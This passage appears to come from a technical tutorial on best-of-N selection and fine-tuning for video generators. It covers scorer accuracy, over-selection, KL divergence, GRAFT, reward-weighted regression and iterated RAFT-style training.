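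The calculation treats human labels as the truth, but people disagree with one another, and this noise makes a scorer look worse than it is. Suppose two annotators agree on 75% of pairs. Under the same model, their judgments correlate at 0.71 with each other, so each correlates at about 0.84 with the quality they are both trying to judge. If the scorer's errors are unrelated to theirs, its correlation with quality is 0.46 / 0.84 = 0.55, and the gain at N = 4 is 0.57.

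Leaving out ties has the opposite effect, because it removes the closest pairs from the test, while a real group of candidates includes them. The calculation also assumes the same correlation for every prompt and normally distributed errors. A scorer that works well for landscapes and fails for hands could have the same average agreement as one that is mediocre at both, but the generator would learn very different things from them.

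### Candidates from one generator are probably harder to rank

VideoReward was trained on pairs of videos from different generators, and its benchmark, VideoGen-RewardBench, seems to consist almost entirely of such pairs. The benchmark has 4,923 videos for 420 prompts and 12 generators, or about one video per generator for each prompt. Best-of-N selection ranks videos from a single generator. These videos share the generator's resolution, style and typical faults, so a scorer can't rank them just by recognising which generator is better.

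If quality varies half as much within one generator as it does across all 12, and the scorer's errors stay the same size, then under the normal model an agreement of 73.59% across generators falls to about 64% within one. The gain at N = 4 would fall from 0.69 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The most direct evidence comes from Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), who built a preference model for video with sound in *VA-Judger*. Before training it, they checked how often Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human annotators. It agreed on 80% of 200 pairs from different generators and 60% of 200 pairs from one generator with different seeds. At 60% agreement, picking the best of four videos would improve quality by only 0.32 standard deviations on average.

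The comparison exaggerates the effect of using a single generator, because Huang and colleagues paired strong generators with a weak one to get obvious differences. With 200 pairs, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about seven points. The difficulty still led them to change their method. They had people label all 9,146 same-generator pairs, then asked Gemini for written comparisons to use as training examples. Only 4,436 of these had a valid format and agreed with the annotators on both the preferred clip and the reasons.

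Results for still images are more encouraging. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* includes a benchmark with 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images per prompt, each marked by annotators as matching the prompt or not. In pairs with one matching and one non-matching image, PickScore scored the matching image higher 73% to 79% of the time, depending on the type of prompt. For BLIP-2, a model without preference training, the range was 57% to 68%. A preference model can therefore often rank images from the same generator correctly, at least when one matches the prompt and the other doesn't.

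Developers can measure this for their own generator by having people compare pairs of its videos made from the same prompt with different seeds. Two hundred pairs are enough to identify a useless scorer but not to predict the gain. A measured agreement of 65% would have a 95% range of roughly 58% to 72%, which corresponds to a gain of 0.27 to 0.65 standard deviations at N = 4. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error for agreement shrinks to about three points either way.

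### A larger N also finds more of the scorer's mistakes

The video with the highest score tends to be both better than average and overrated. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.46, 79% of the winner's lead in score is error. The winner of four candidates appears to be 2.23 standard deviations of quality above average but is really 0.48 above. With sixteen, the apparent lead is 3.82 and the real one is 0.82. This is over-selection, in which the winner still improves as N grows but its score overstates its quality by more and more.

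Quality can actually fall if the scorer has a serious blind spot. Suppose that 2% of a generator's videos are almost motionless and that the scorer ranks these above everything else, although people would place them 2 standard deviations below average. If the scorer has a correlation of 0.46 on all other videos, the results are:

| N | Prompts with a motionless winner | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
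| 2 | 4% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.28 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.04 |
| 64 | 73% | −1.15 |

N = 4 is the best choice here, although the average score keeps rising at larger N. Even with four candidates, motionless clips are four times as common among the selected clips as in the base model's output, and the generator then trains on them. This is reward hacking through selection, because the score rises without the videos getting closer to what people want.

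*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* also describes an experiment in which five scorers each chose the best of N images per prompt, with N set to 16, 64 or 256. The images chosen by BLIP-2 got worse as N grew. CLIP's choices sometimes looked less realistic at high N, and ImageReward's sometimes showed objects that were only partly visible.

The researchers drew these conclusions from sample images and did not measure a trend. On their benchmark's two-object prompts, however, BLIP-2's highest scores were still its most reliable ones for text matching. Its average precision, which is higher when matching images rank near the top, was 0.58 for its top five images and 0.52 for its top 25. The decline at 256 images may have affected realism more than text matching, or it may have appeared only at scores more extreme than a set of 50 images contains.

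VideoReward has a similar weakness. Its developers warn that it can keep giving high scores after people see a marked drop in video quality. They attribute this to methods that use the scorer's gradient, which the generator can learn to exploit. Best-of-N fine-tuning doesn't use that gradient, so it can only pick up faults that the base model already produces by chance. This gives some protection at N = 4, but much less at N = 256.

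### Scorers that favour still clips

The motionless clips in that example were invented, but two common VBench metrics do score such clips at or near the maximum. Subject consistency compares the image features of each frame with those of the first and previous frames, so a clip with identical frames gets a similarity of 1, the maximum. Motion smoothness removes every other frame, reconstructs the missing frames from their neighbours and measures the error. A good reconstruction of a frozen clip has almost no error, so the score is close to the maximum.

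Oshima and colleagues warn that optimising only for consistency or frame quality can reduce the amount of motion. VBench's dynamic degree, which measures how far things move between frames, instead favours more motion, even when the prompt doesn't call for it.

One solution, called reward calibration, is to combine six metrics and adjust their weights to match an overall judgment. Latte, an open generator, produced 64 videos for each prompt, and Gemini and GPT-4o rated each video from 1 to 10. A search over weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for every metric then selected the combination whose total correlated best with the ratings.

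A calibrated mixture of metrics matched the ratings better than any single metric, and the best mixture depended on the prompts. Dynamic degree received a large weight for prompts describing a lot of movement and a smaller one for calmer scenes, where consistency and smoothness predicted the ratings better. A fixed set of weights can therefore favour clips with too little movement when the prompt describes a football match, and clips with too much when it describes a portrait.

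With five possible weights for each of six metrics, there are more than 15,000 combinations, so the best one will partly fit noise in the data. But Oshima and colleagues found that weights chosen on two sets of prompts also improved results on a third. The larger limitation is that they calibrated the weights to AI ratings, so the mixture inherits any bias that Gemini or GPT-4o has. For best-of-N selection, developers should also calculate the correlation separately within each prompt. A metric can correlate well overall just because some prompts produce better videos than others, and that doesn't help rank the candidates for one prompt.

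Preference models can learn to penalise stillness directly. VideoReward's annotators had instructions to consider whether movement was clear and to mark down still scenes. A developer can check whether any scorer favours still clips by comparing the dynamic degree of the winners with that of all candidates. If the winners move much less, the scorer probably does favour them, and fine-tuning will pass that preference on to the generator.

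### Combining several scores, and what a weighted sum hides

Best-of-N selection needs a single ranking, so a scorer with several dimensions has to combine them. VideoReward's developers take the plain average of visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. An average lets a strength in one dimension make up for a failure in another. For the kite prompt from the first section, a scorer with three dimensions might give these invented results, in standard deviations from the group's average:

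| Seed | What the video shows | Visual | Motion | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A red kite in the sky, no child | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | A child releases a red kite, which climbs | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | A child whose arm melts into the string | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4 | A child holds a red kite and never lets go | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The preference model ranks the video from seed 1 first because it looks beautiful, although the child in the prompt is missing. If this happens often, fine-tuning on the top-ranked videos means the generator learns to drop difficult parts of the prompt.

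Equal weights also do not guarantee equal influence. If visual scores vary by 2 points among the candidates and text scores by 0.2, averaging them ranks the candidates almost entirely by visual quality. VideoReward puts the dimensions on a common scale using a validation set that covers many prompts and generators. The spread of each dimension can be quite different for a single generator, so the developer should measure it on actual candidates.

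An experiment in the same paper shows how much the weights can matter. The developers steered a generator during denoising with a weighted sum of the three rewards, then used reward scores to compare the results with unsteered videos:

| Weights (visual : motion : text) | Wins on visual quality | Wins on motion quality | Wins on text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 61% | 46% | 70% |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.8 | 67% | 64% | 61% |
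| 0.5 : 0.5 : 0 | 86% | 93% | 27% |

With no weight on text alignment, the steered videos followed their prompts less well than the unsteered ones in almost three quarters of cases. Steering is a stronger intervention than choosing among four finished videos, but selection can also favor videos that follow their prompts less well.

One alternative is to require the winner to be best in every dimension, but few groups would have such a video. With four candidates and three unrelated dimensions, the chance of having one is 1 in 16, though it is higher if the dimensions are positively correlated.

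Combining separate scorers offers another safeguard, because they may not share the same blind spots. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* averages the scores of ImageReward and PickScore and, for some prompts, subtracts a penalty when they disagree:

$$r=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the $k$ scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Before averaging, the researchers adjusted each score by comparing it with the scores the same image received for slightly altered prompts, such as "three dogs" instead of "two dogs". PickScore alone ranked a matching image above a non-matching one 76% of the time. The adjustment raised this to 78%, and adding the second scorer with the penalty raised it to 82%. The penalty does not help when all the scorers make the same mistake, which is likely if they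 were trained on similar data.

A minimum score for the most important dimension is simpler. In the kite example, requiring an above-average text score leaves seeds 2 and 4, and seed 2 wins. Every group has an above-average candidate unless all its scores are equal, so this rule keeps almost every prompt, but it cannot reject a group in which every video is bad. A fixed minimum can reject such a group, provided the developer checks it against human judgments on a range of prompts. When no candidate passes, it is better to generate a few more for that prompt before dropping it, because good examples are most useful for the prompts that fail most often.

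## Fine-tuning the generator on the winner

After ranking, each prompt has one winning video, and the generator trains on these prompt-video pairs with its ordinary loss. A short calculation gives the exact distribution of the winning videos and its distance from the base model. The trained model only approximates that distribution, and how closely depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

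### One training step

For a rectified-flow model, one update on one winner has five parts:

1. The encoder compresses the winning video to a latent $z^*$.
2. The training program draws a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and a block of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape as $z^*$.
3. It mixes the two into $x_t=(1-t)z^*+t\epsilon$.
4. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt $c$, and predicts a velocity.
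5. The program squares the difference between this prediction and the true velocity, $\epsilon-z^*$, and adjusts the weights to make it smaller.

The loss is the average of that squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(c,z^*),\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\lVert(\epsilon-z^*)-u_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $u_\theta$ for its predicted velocity, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over winners, noise levels and noise. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared differences over every element of the latent. A model that predicts noise instead of velocity uses the loss from the first section, with the winner in place of the filmed video.

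The two losses weight noise levels differently. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* derives that, in a flow model, the squared error in the noise equals $(1-t)^2$ times the squared error in the velocity. Switching a flow model to the noise loss would cut the weight of an example at $t=0.9$ to a hundredth, so the model would learn very little about the early steps that settle the coarse structure. The paper drops this factor from its reward-weighted loss because results were better without it. The safe choice is to keep the base model's loss and the way it samples $t$.

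Fine-tuning doesn't require the winner's seed, solver or partly denoised latents, and each update uses only one noise level, even if the video took 50 steps to generate. The winner's latent is still worth saving along with the video file, because ordinary video compression leaves blocky artifacts that a generator trained on re-encoded files would learn.

### The distribution behind the winners

For a single prompt, let $p(x)$ be the probability density with which the base model generates video $x$, let $r(x)$ be its score, and let $F(s)$ be the share of the base model's videos that score at most $s$. Video $x$ wins if it is one of the N candidates and the other N − 1 all score lower. It can occupy any of N positions, and each rival scores lower with probability $F(r(x))$, so the winner has the density

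$$q_N(x)=N\,F(r(x))^{N-1}\,p(x)$$

The factor in front of $p(x)$ shows how much more or less common a video becomes:

| Where the video's score ranks | Factor at N = 4 | Factor at N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| 75th percentile | 1.69 | 0.21 |
| 90th percentile | 2.92 | 3.29 |
| 99th percentile | 3.88 | 13.8 |

Best-of-N selection can make a video at most N times as common as it is under the base model. If the child releases the kite in one out of 1,000 videos from the base model, best-of-four selection can raise that to at most one in 250.

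This distribution is also the solution to a standard reinforcement learning problem, finding a distribution $q$ that gives a high reward $R$ and stays close to the base model.

$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[R(x)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(q(x)/p(x)\big)$ over videos drawn from $q$, and $\alpha$ sets the price of moving away. The solution is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{R(x)/\alpha}$. Setting this equal to $q_N$ and taking logarithms gives

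$$\frac{R(x)}{\alpha}=(N-1)\log F(r(x))$$

with the leading N absorbed into the normalising constant. Best-of-N selection therefore maximises a reshaped reward that depends only on a video's rank. The reshaped reward is 0 for the best possible video and falls steeply towards the bottom. At N = 4 the median video gets −2.08, while the gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles is only 0.29. Most of the pressure goes into avoiding poor videos.

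Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, extend this result to a family of selection rules they call GRAFT (generalized rejection sampling fine-tuning). For any rule that favours higher scores, $R(x)/\alpha$ is the logarithm of the probability that the rule accepts $x$. With one winner, that probability is $F^{N-1}$. Their main text gives the logarithm as $N \log F$, but their general formula and two-candidate example both give $(N-1) \log F$.

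The result is more useful for diffusion models than for language models. A KL penalty normally requires the probability of each output, which diffusion models can't readily provide. Reinforcement learning methods therefore drop the penalty or apply it to the whole denoising path, which Anil and colleagues describe as a source of instability or weaker results. Selection builds the penalty into the data, so there is no need to compute it.

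### How far the winners are from the base model

The winner's percentile is the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average logarithm of that maximum is −1/N. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_N\,\|\,p)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The divergence almost triples, from 0.64 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) at N = 4 to 1.84 at N = 16, while the expected gain in score rises by 72%. A small divergence is desirable because it suggests that the model keeps most of its other abilities.

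The formula assumes independent candidates and no ties. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a model with a finite set of outputs, the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. It is close to exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the N candidates. In the paper's counterexample, a model produces two outputs with equal probability, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.

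Two seeds practically never give identical videos, so repeated videos are not a concern, but tied scores can be. If a scorer only passes or fails videos, half of them pass, and ties are broken at random, the divergence at N = 16 is 0.69, compared with 1.84 without ties. When the scorer gives no ties, the divergence is the same for every prompt, even one whose candidates are all equally good.

### Why the trained model only approximates the target

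With one winner per prompt, the training set contains a single draw from each prompt's $q_N$. The training loss is lowest for a model that generates that one video for its prompt, whatever the seed. To produce a useful model, training has to stop well before this point, while the network is still learning what winners for different prompts have in common.

A short fine-tuning run usually leaves the model closer to the base model than $q_N$ is. A long run can move it much further away, because the loss has no term for that distance. The 0.64 nats figure applies to the training data and does not limit how far the fine-tuned model can move.

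Anil and colleagues' experiments with Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator, give some idea of the shortfall. They scored images with VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and fine-tuned on the winners for the 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench, used here as an image benchmark. On those same prompts, the average score rose from 66.32 to 69.41 with the best of 4 images and to 71.20 with the best of 100. Under the normal model, the winners' lead over an average candidate should be 2.4 times as large at N = 100 as at N = 4, but the trained model's gain was only 1.6 times as large. Part of the difference may come from VQAScore's upper limit of 100, which leaves less room for the best images to stand out.

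### P-GRAFT: changing only the early steps

Anil and colleagues' second method, P-GRAFT (partial GRAFT), fine-tunes the generator only for the noisier part of the denoising process. The developer generates complete candidates and scores them as usual, and also saves each one's latent from an intermediate step. The winner's saved latent becomes the training example, and the network trains only on noise levels above that step's. At generation time, the fine-tuned model runs the early steps and the base model runs the rest. Anil and colleagues trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network, so switching to the base model only requires turning those matrices off.

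Choosing where to switch involves a trade-off. A very noisy latent is a poor predictor of the final score, so the training signal is unreliable. But the function that the network must learn is also simpler at high noise, and Anil and colleagues prove that it approaches the one for pure Gaussian noise exponentially fast. In Stable Diffusion v2, the score variance still unsettled fell by more than half in the first quarter of the steps, from 0.0193 to 0.0080, and was down to 0.0019 after three quarters.

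One of their tests used best-of-four selection on 5,600 training prompts from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark for complex image prompts. They measured VQAScore on its validation prompts and on two other benchmarks:

| Steps run by the fine-tuned model | T2I-CompBench++ | GenAI-Bench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.20 | 66.87 | 73.49 |
| First 25% | 74.30 | 69.51 | 78.50 |
| First 50% | 75.37 | 70.73 | 79.25 |
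| First 75% | 76.15 | 71.42 | 80.29 |
| All (ordinary GRAFT) | 75.88 | 70.97 | 79.57 |

Plain best-of-N fine-tuning (bottom row) improved the score on prompts the model had not seen. P-GRAFT added another 0.3 to 0.7 points. Fine-tuning only the first quarter of the steps gave about two thirds to four fifths of the full gain, depending on the benchmark.

Anil and colleagues also tried the reverse order, running the base model first and the fine-tuned model for the last half of the steps. With the best of 100 images, this scored 68.05, compared with 70.97 when the fine-tuned model ran the first half. P-GRAFT's advantage was clearer for molecules. It raised the share that were chemically stable from 90.50% to 92.61%, while ordinary GRAFT reached only 90.76% with nine times as many sampling rounds.

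VQAScore was used both to select the training images and to evaluate the results, so the table shows that the generator learned to produce images that score well on VQAScore. It doesn't show whether people would prefer the new images. VQAScore also measures how well an image matches its prompt, which depends heavily on composition. Sharpness and fine texture probably depend more on the late denoising steps, which P-GRAFT leaves to the base model.

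The case for P-GRAFT is even weaker for video, because Anil and colleagues did not test it there and many video models use deterministic solvers. With such a solver, the intermediate latent determines the final video, so by their own analysis P-GRAFT and GRAFT have the same target distribution. Any advantage of P-GRAFT would have to come from its easier learning problem. It is also less convenient than ordinary fine-tuning because it requires saved latents and an adjusted noise schedule.

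### Hard and soft selection

Best-of-N fine-tuning gives the winner a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. Other rules multiply each candidate's loss by a different weight. For the four kite videos from the first section, with scores of 0.42, 0.71, 0.18 and 0.66, the weights within the group would be:

| Rule | No child | Releases the kite | Melted arm | Never lets go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
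| Best of four | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top two | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Every score above 0.4 | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| RWR, weight $e^{r}$ | 23% | 30% | 18% | 29% |
| RWR, weight $e^{5r}$ | 11% | 48% | 3% | 37% |

RWR uses the near miss, but its result depends on the scale of the scores. With weights of $e^r$, the video with the melted arm gets more than half as much influence as the winner. Thresholding and RWR also give easy prompts more total weight than hard ones, as the filter in Chaudhry's experiment did.

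Top-K selection keeps the best K of M candidates, with the reshaped reward

$$\frac{R(x)}{\alpha}=\log\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\binom{M-1}{k}F^{M-1-k}(1-F)^k$$

where $F$ is short for $F(r(x))$. Keeping the top 25 of 100 accepts the same share of candidates as keeping the best of four, but under the normal model the selected videos average 1.26 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.03. A group of four sometimes contains no good video and sometimes two, and best-of-four takes exactly one either way. In Anil and colleagues' GenAI-Bench test, the top 25 of 100 led to a score of 70.02, compared with 69.41 for the best of four. That small improvement took 25 times as many images.

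The most direct comparison of a threshold with RWR comes from Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*. They worked with BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes a passage of reasoning before it generates an image. For about 3,500 prompts that BAGEL often got wrong, they generated 357,300 samples. Each sample's score was the probability that a vision-language model would answer "yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt. Their rejection sampling kept the 204,181 samples (57%) with a score of at least 0.5 and weighted them equally. RWR used all the samples, with weights of $e^{5r}$:

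| Training | GenEval | DPG-Bench | WISE | Text in images | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 84.01 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.209 |
| All samples, equal weights | 0.79 | 83.57 | 0.68 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.78 | 83.82 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.134 |
| RWR on the image loss | 0.80 | 83.60 | 0.70 | 0.077 | 0.144 |
| RWR on both losses | 0.83 | 84.37 | 0.72 | 0.189 | 0.141 |

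GenEval and DPG-Bench test whether images match their prompts, WISE tests world knowledge, and the last two columns come from OneIG-Bench. RWR applied to both the text and image losses beat rejection sampling on every metric Chen and colleagues report. Rejection sampling did not clearly improve on the untrained model anywhere in the table.

The result is limited evidence about best-of-N fine-tuning. The filter kept 57% of the samples, which is much weaker selection than keeping a quarter, and it applied a single threshold to all prompts. A video generator also has no text loss to weight, so the closer comparison is RWR on the image loss. It did better than rejection sampling on GenEval and text in images, tied on WISE and did worse on DPG-Bench.

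The diversity scores in the table fell by about a third in every trained version, including the one that used all samples with equal weights. Most of the loss therefore came from training on generated samples, and selection added little. This makes the result relevant to any method that trains on a model's own output.

For video, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *LiFT*, applied reward weighting to CogVideoX-2B. They generated 40,000 videos with the model, and their scorer rated each one "Good", "Normal" or "Bad" on three dimensions: matching the prompt, smooth motion and fidelity. The ratings counted as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, and their average became the weight. To this they added about 20,000 real videos with captions:

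$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big],\qquad\lambda=1$$

Diffusion training uses the denoising error in place of $-\log p_\theta$. A video that is good on two dimensions and bad on the third gets a weight of 0.62, more than two thirds of a flawless video's weight. Wang and colleagues also tried rejection sampling, which kept only videos rated "Good" on all three dimensions.

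With the larger of two scorers, reward weighting raised VBench's subject consistency from 94.58 to 96.82 and its dynamic degree from 60.22 to 62.85, so the gain in consistency did not come from reduced motion. The model outperformed CogVideoX-5B, which is more than twice its size, on all 16 VBench metrics. Rejection sampling also beat the base model but scored slightly lower than reward weighting. Wang and colleagues did not test the 20,000 real videos separately, so an unknown part of these gains may come from the quality of those clips rather than from the scorer.

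*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* found almost no difference between training on the preferred videos alone, which gave a VBench total of 82.31, and RWR, which gave 82.27. Both scored below the base model's 83.19. But the paper's training videos came from other generators, so the derivation of $q_N$ does not apply to them.

None of these video experiments compared RWR with fine-tuning on the best of N candidates per prompt. On this evidence, soft weighting may have a slight advantage, but best-of-N has one fewer setting to tune.

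### Settings, and what goes wrong

Published runs give reasonable starting values:

| | Anil and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Images | Video | Text and images |
| Weights trained | LoRA | All transformer blocks | Text and image parameters |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Real examples added | No | About 20,000 videos | No |

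These studies were not designed to provoke failures. The symptoms below are inferences from the loss and the sampling procedure, for a developer to check.

Comparing the winners with the candidates can expose a biased scorer. Adding the fine-tuned model's output on new prompts to the comparison helps locate other faults. If the winners look fine but the new output doesn't, the problem is in training.

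**LoRA or full weights.** Training all the weights gives the model more room to memorise winners and to lose abilities that the training prompts don't exercise. The damage would show first on prompts unlike the training set, as missing objects, distorted faces or weaker motion. LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, limits this damage, and a developer can turn it down or off after training. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* used LoRA because long training with its version of DPO badly damaged video quality. If the LoRA is too small, the model barely changes even on training prompts. Anil and colleagues didn't see this problem with ranks (the size of the added matrices) from 4 to 10, and scores varied by less than half a point across that range.

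**Learning rate.** LoRA usually tolerates a higher rate than full fine-tuning, and the values in the table fit that pattern. If the rate is too high, the network's predictions become inaccurate at every noise level. Errors in the early sampling steps would distort shapes and movement, while errors in the last steps would leave blur, grain or flicker. These faults should appear within the first few hundred updates and on every kind of prompt, which distinguishes them from memorisation. If the rate is too low, fine-tuning hardly changes the output for a fixed seed.

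**Number of epochs.** An epoch is one pass through all the winners. Anil and colleagues used 10, which for 1,600 winners and a batch size of 8 means 2,000 updates. Each pass uses new noise, which makes repetition less harmful, but eventually the model starts to copy the winners. Different seeds then give nearly the same video for a training prompt, and a background or camera move from one winner appears in videos for unrelated prompts. The training loss is a poor warning of this because it varies with the random noise levels. Better checks are the loss on held-out winners, measured with fixed noise, and videos generated from a fixed set of new prompts at every checkpoint.

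Wang and colleagues added real clips to the fine-tuning data because generated ones often have low temporal consistency, so a face or a shirt changes from frame to frame. Training on generated winners alone can reinforce such faults, along with weak or floating motion. However, real footage may introduce watermarks, captions and camera shake into the output, and if the real clips greatly outnumber the winners, the effect of selection disappears. A second run on the same real clips without the winners would show whether the winners or the real clips are responsible for any improvement.

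**Guidance.** At each step, most generators make one prediction with the prompt, $u_c$, and one without it, $u_\varnothing$, and then exaggerate the difference:

$$u=u_\varnothing+w\,(u_c-u_\varnothing)$$

The guidance scale $w$ is often well above 1, and Anil and colleagues sampled at 7.5. Guidance therefore exaggerates the winners, and the loss trains the unguided prediction $u_c$ to reproduce them. When a user then generates with the same $w$, guidance exaggerates the output a second time. The likely signs are saturated colour, hard contrast and less variety between seeds. Lowering the guidance when generating candidates would avoid this but could give worse winners. It is easier to try several values of $w$ on the fine-tuned model. If the best value is lower than before, the model has absorbed some of the guidance, and any comparison at the old setting puts the fine-tuned model at a disadvantage.

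### What the loss cannot do

The rejected videos never enter the loss, so no update directly makes a bad video less likely. Raising the winners' probability lowers that of other videos, since probabilities must add up to one, but the loss does not control which videos become less likely. DPO, by contrast, also trains on the rejected video.

The fine-tuned generator can fall far short of the target distribution. If 10% of videos have melted arms and always lose to videos without them, a winner has melted arms only when all four candidates do, which happens for one prompt in 10,000. The target distribution is therefore almost free of the fault. But the network is trained on only 10,000 videos without melted arms, and no example is marked as wrong. If it generalises poorly, its videos will still have melted arms much more often than the winners do.

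The loss also trains the model to copy the whole winner, with equal weight on every element of the latent. In a video of a child with a kite, a bent horizon in the background counts as much as the child's hand. A fault that has no effect on the score is as common among the winners as among the candidates, so fine-tuning doesn't train the model to avoid it. If every candidate has the fault, the model can learn an alternative only from outside examples, such as real video.

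## Running one round or several

A developer can run one round of generating, ranking and fine-tuning, or several. In the offline form, the base model generates all the candidates once, and every training run uses the same winners. In the iterated form, each round's candidates come from the newest version of the model, so the training data stay on-policy. Offline data are easier to inspect and reuse. Iteration can improve the model more because the second round selects among videos that are already better on average.

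A short calculation gives the upper limit. Suppose that fine-tuning reproduced the winners' distribution exactly. If a share $F(s)$ of the base model's videos score at most $s$, that share becomes $F(s)^N$ after one round. The next round raises it to the power N again, so after $t$ rounds

$$F_t(s)=F(s)^{N^t}$$

Two ideal rounds with N = 4 therefore equal one round with N = 16. The last column below applies this to the invented scorer from the section on ranking, which puts almost motionless clips above everything else:

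| Rounds, N = 4 | Videos generated per prompt | Equivalent N in one round | Gain in score (standard deviations) | KL divergence from the base model | Motionless winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 8% |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 28% |
| 3 | 12 | 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 73% |

Three rounds with N = 4 need 12 videos per prompt, instead of the 64 needed for a single round with N = 64, but they amplify the scorer's mistakes just as much. A developer who thinks of the setting as "N = 4" could easily miss this.

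### RAFT

Dong and colleagues gave the standard description of the iterated form, which they call RAFT. Each round applies the four-line loop from the first section to a new batch of prompts, with K candidates per prompt from the current model. The rounds end when the reward stops rising. Dong and colleagues describe this as the model learning repeatedly from its own best-of-K policy. As the model improves, so does the best of its K outputs, which gives the next round a better target.

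Their main experiment used a language model, LLaMA-7B, with 2,048 prompts per round. Runs with K = 8 took about 15 to 18 rounds to level off, and runs with K = 16 or 32 took 10 to 12. In one series with K = 8, the average reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.18, but the best of eight outputs from the starting model averaged 2.91. The two averages may come from different prompts, but the gap suggests that many rounds of training can raise the reward less than a single round would if it taught the model to match its best-of-eight outputs perfectly.

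For images, Dong and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had largely lost the ability to make good pictures at 256 × 256 pixels after training at a higher resolution. They used ten single-word prompts, such as "airplane" and "frog", and the reward came from a model that predicts how attractive people find a picture. RAFT clearly improved the images, including those for words outside the training set. Training took 8.4 minutes on one A40 graphics card, compared with 415 minutes for DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that reached similar scores. The test was favourable because the model only had to recover an earlier ability. A second experiment used CLIP scores to make 512 × 512 images match their prompts better, but the only evidence that it worked is a set of example pictures.

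### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if the loop continues indefinitely. Their starting point was image services that offer four pictures per request and let the user enlarge one, which may later enter a training set. They assume that people choose with some randomness. Among K samples, sample $x_k$ wins with probability

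$$P(x_k\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

This formula extends Bradley-Terry from two samples to K, where $r$ is the reward. Best-of-N selection is stricter because it always picks the sample with the highest reward, even if the margin is tiny.

When K is large, each round multiplies the probability of a video by a factor proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. After $t$ rounds, the distribution is

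$$p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

This solves the reward problem with a KL penalty from the previous section, with penalty weight $\alpha = 1/t$. Each further round therefore reduces the penalty for moving away from the base model.

The average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least an amount that depends on its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

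Here $r_*$ is the highest reward the base model can reach. Selection can't improve a model whose samples all have the same reward. As the average reward approaches $r_*$, the variance of the reward shrinks to zero. In the limit, the model generates only videos with the maximum reward, in the same relative proportions as the base model. Variety that doesn't affect the reward would survive, but a preference model rarely gives two different videos exactly the same score.

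The proof assumes that the reward never changes and has an upper limit, and that the base model already produces some outputs with the maximum reward. It also assumes that the model can represent any distribution and fits the selected data perfectly. A real generator learns from a finite set of selected videos and makes errors that can accumulate from round to round, so the theory describes only the effect of selection.

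For a small example, suppose that a model films the child and the kite in three ways, all of which follow the prompt. The preference model gives close-ups a reward of 0, wide shots 0.5 and aerial shots 1. With the large-K formula, the shares change as follows:

| Round | Close-up | Wide shot | Aerial shot | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.38 |
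| 2 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 15% | 34% | 51% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 2% | 98% | 0.99 |
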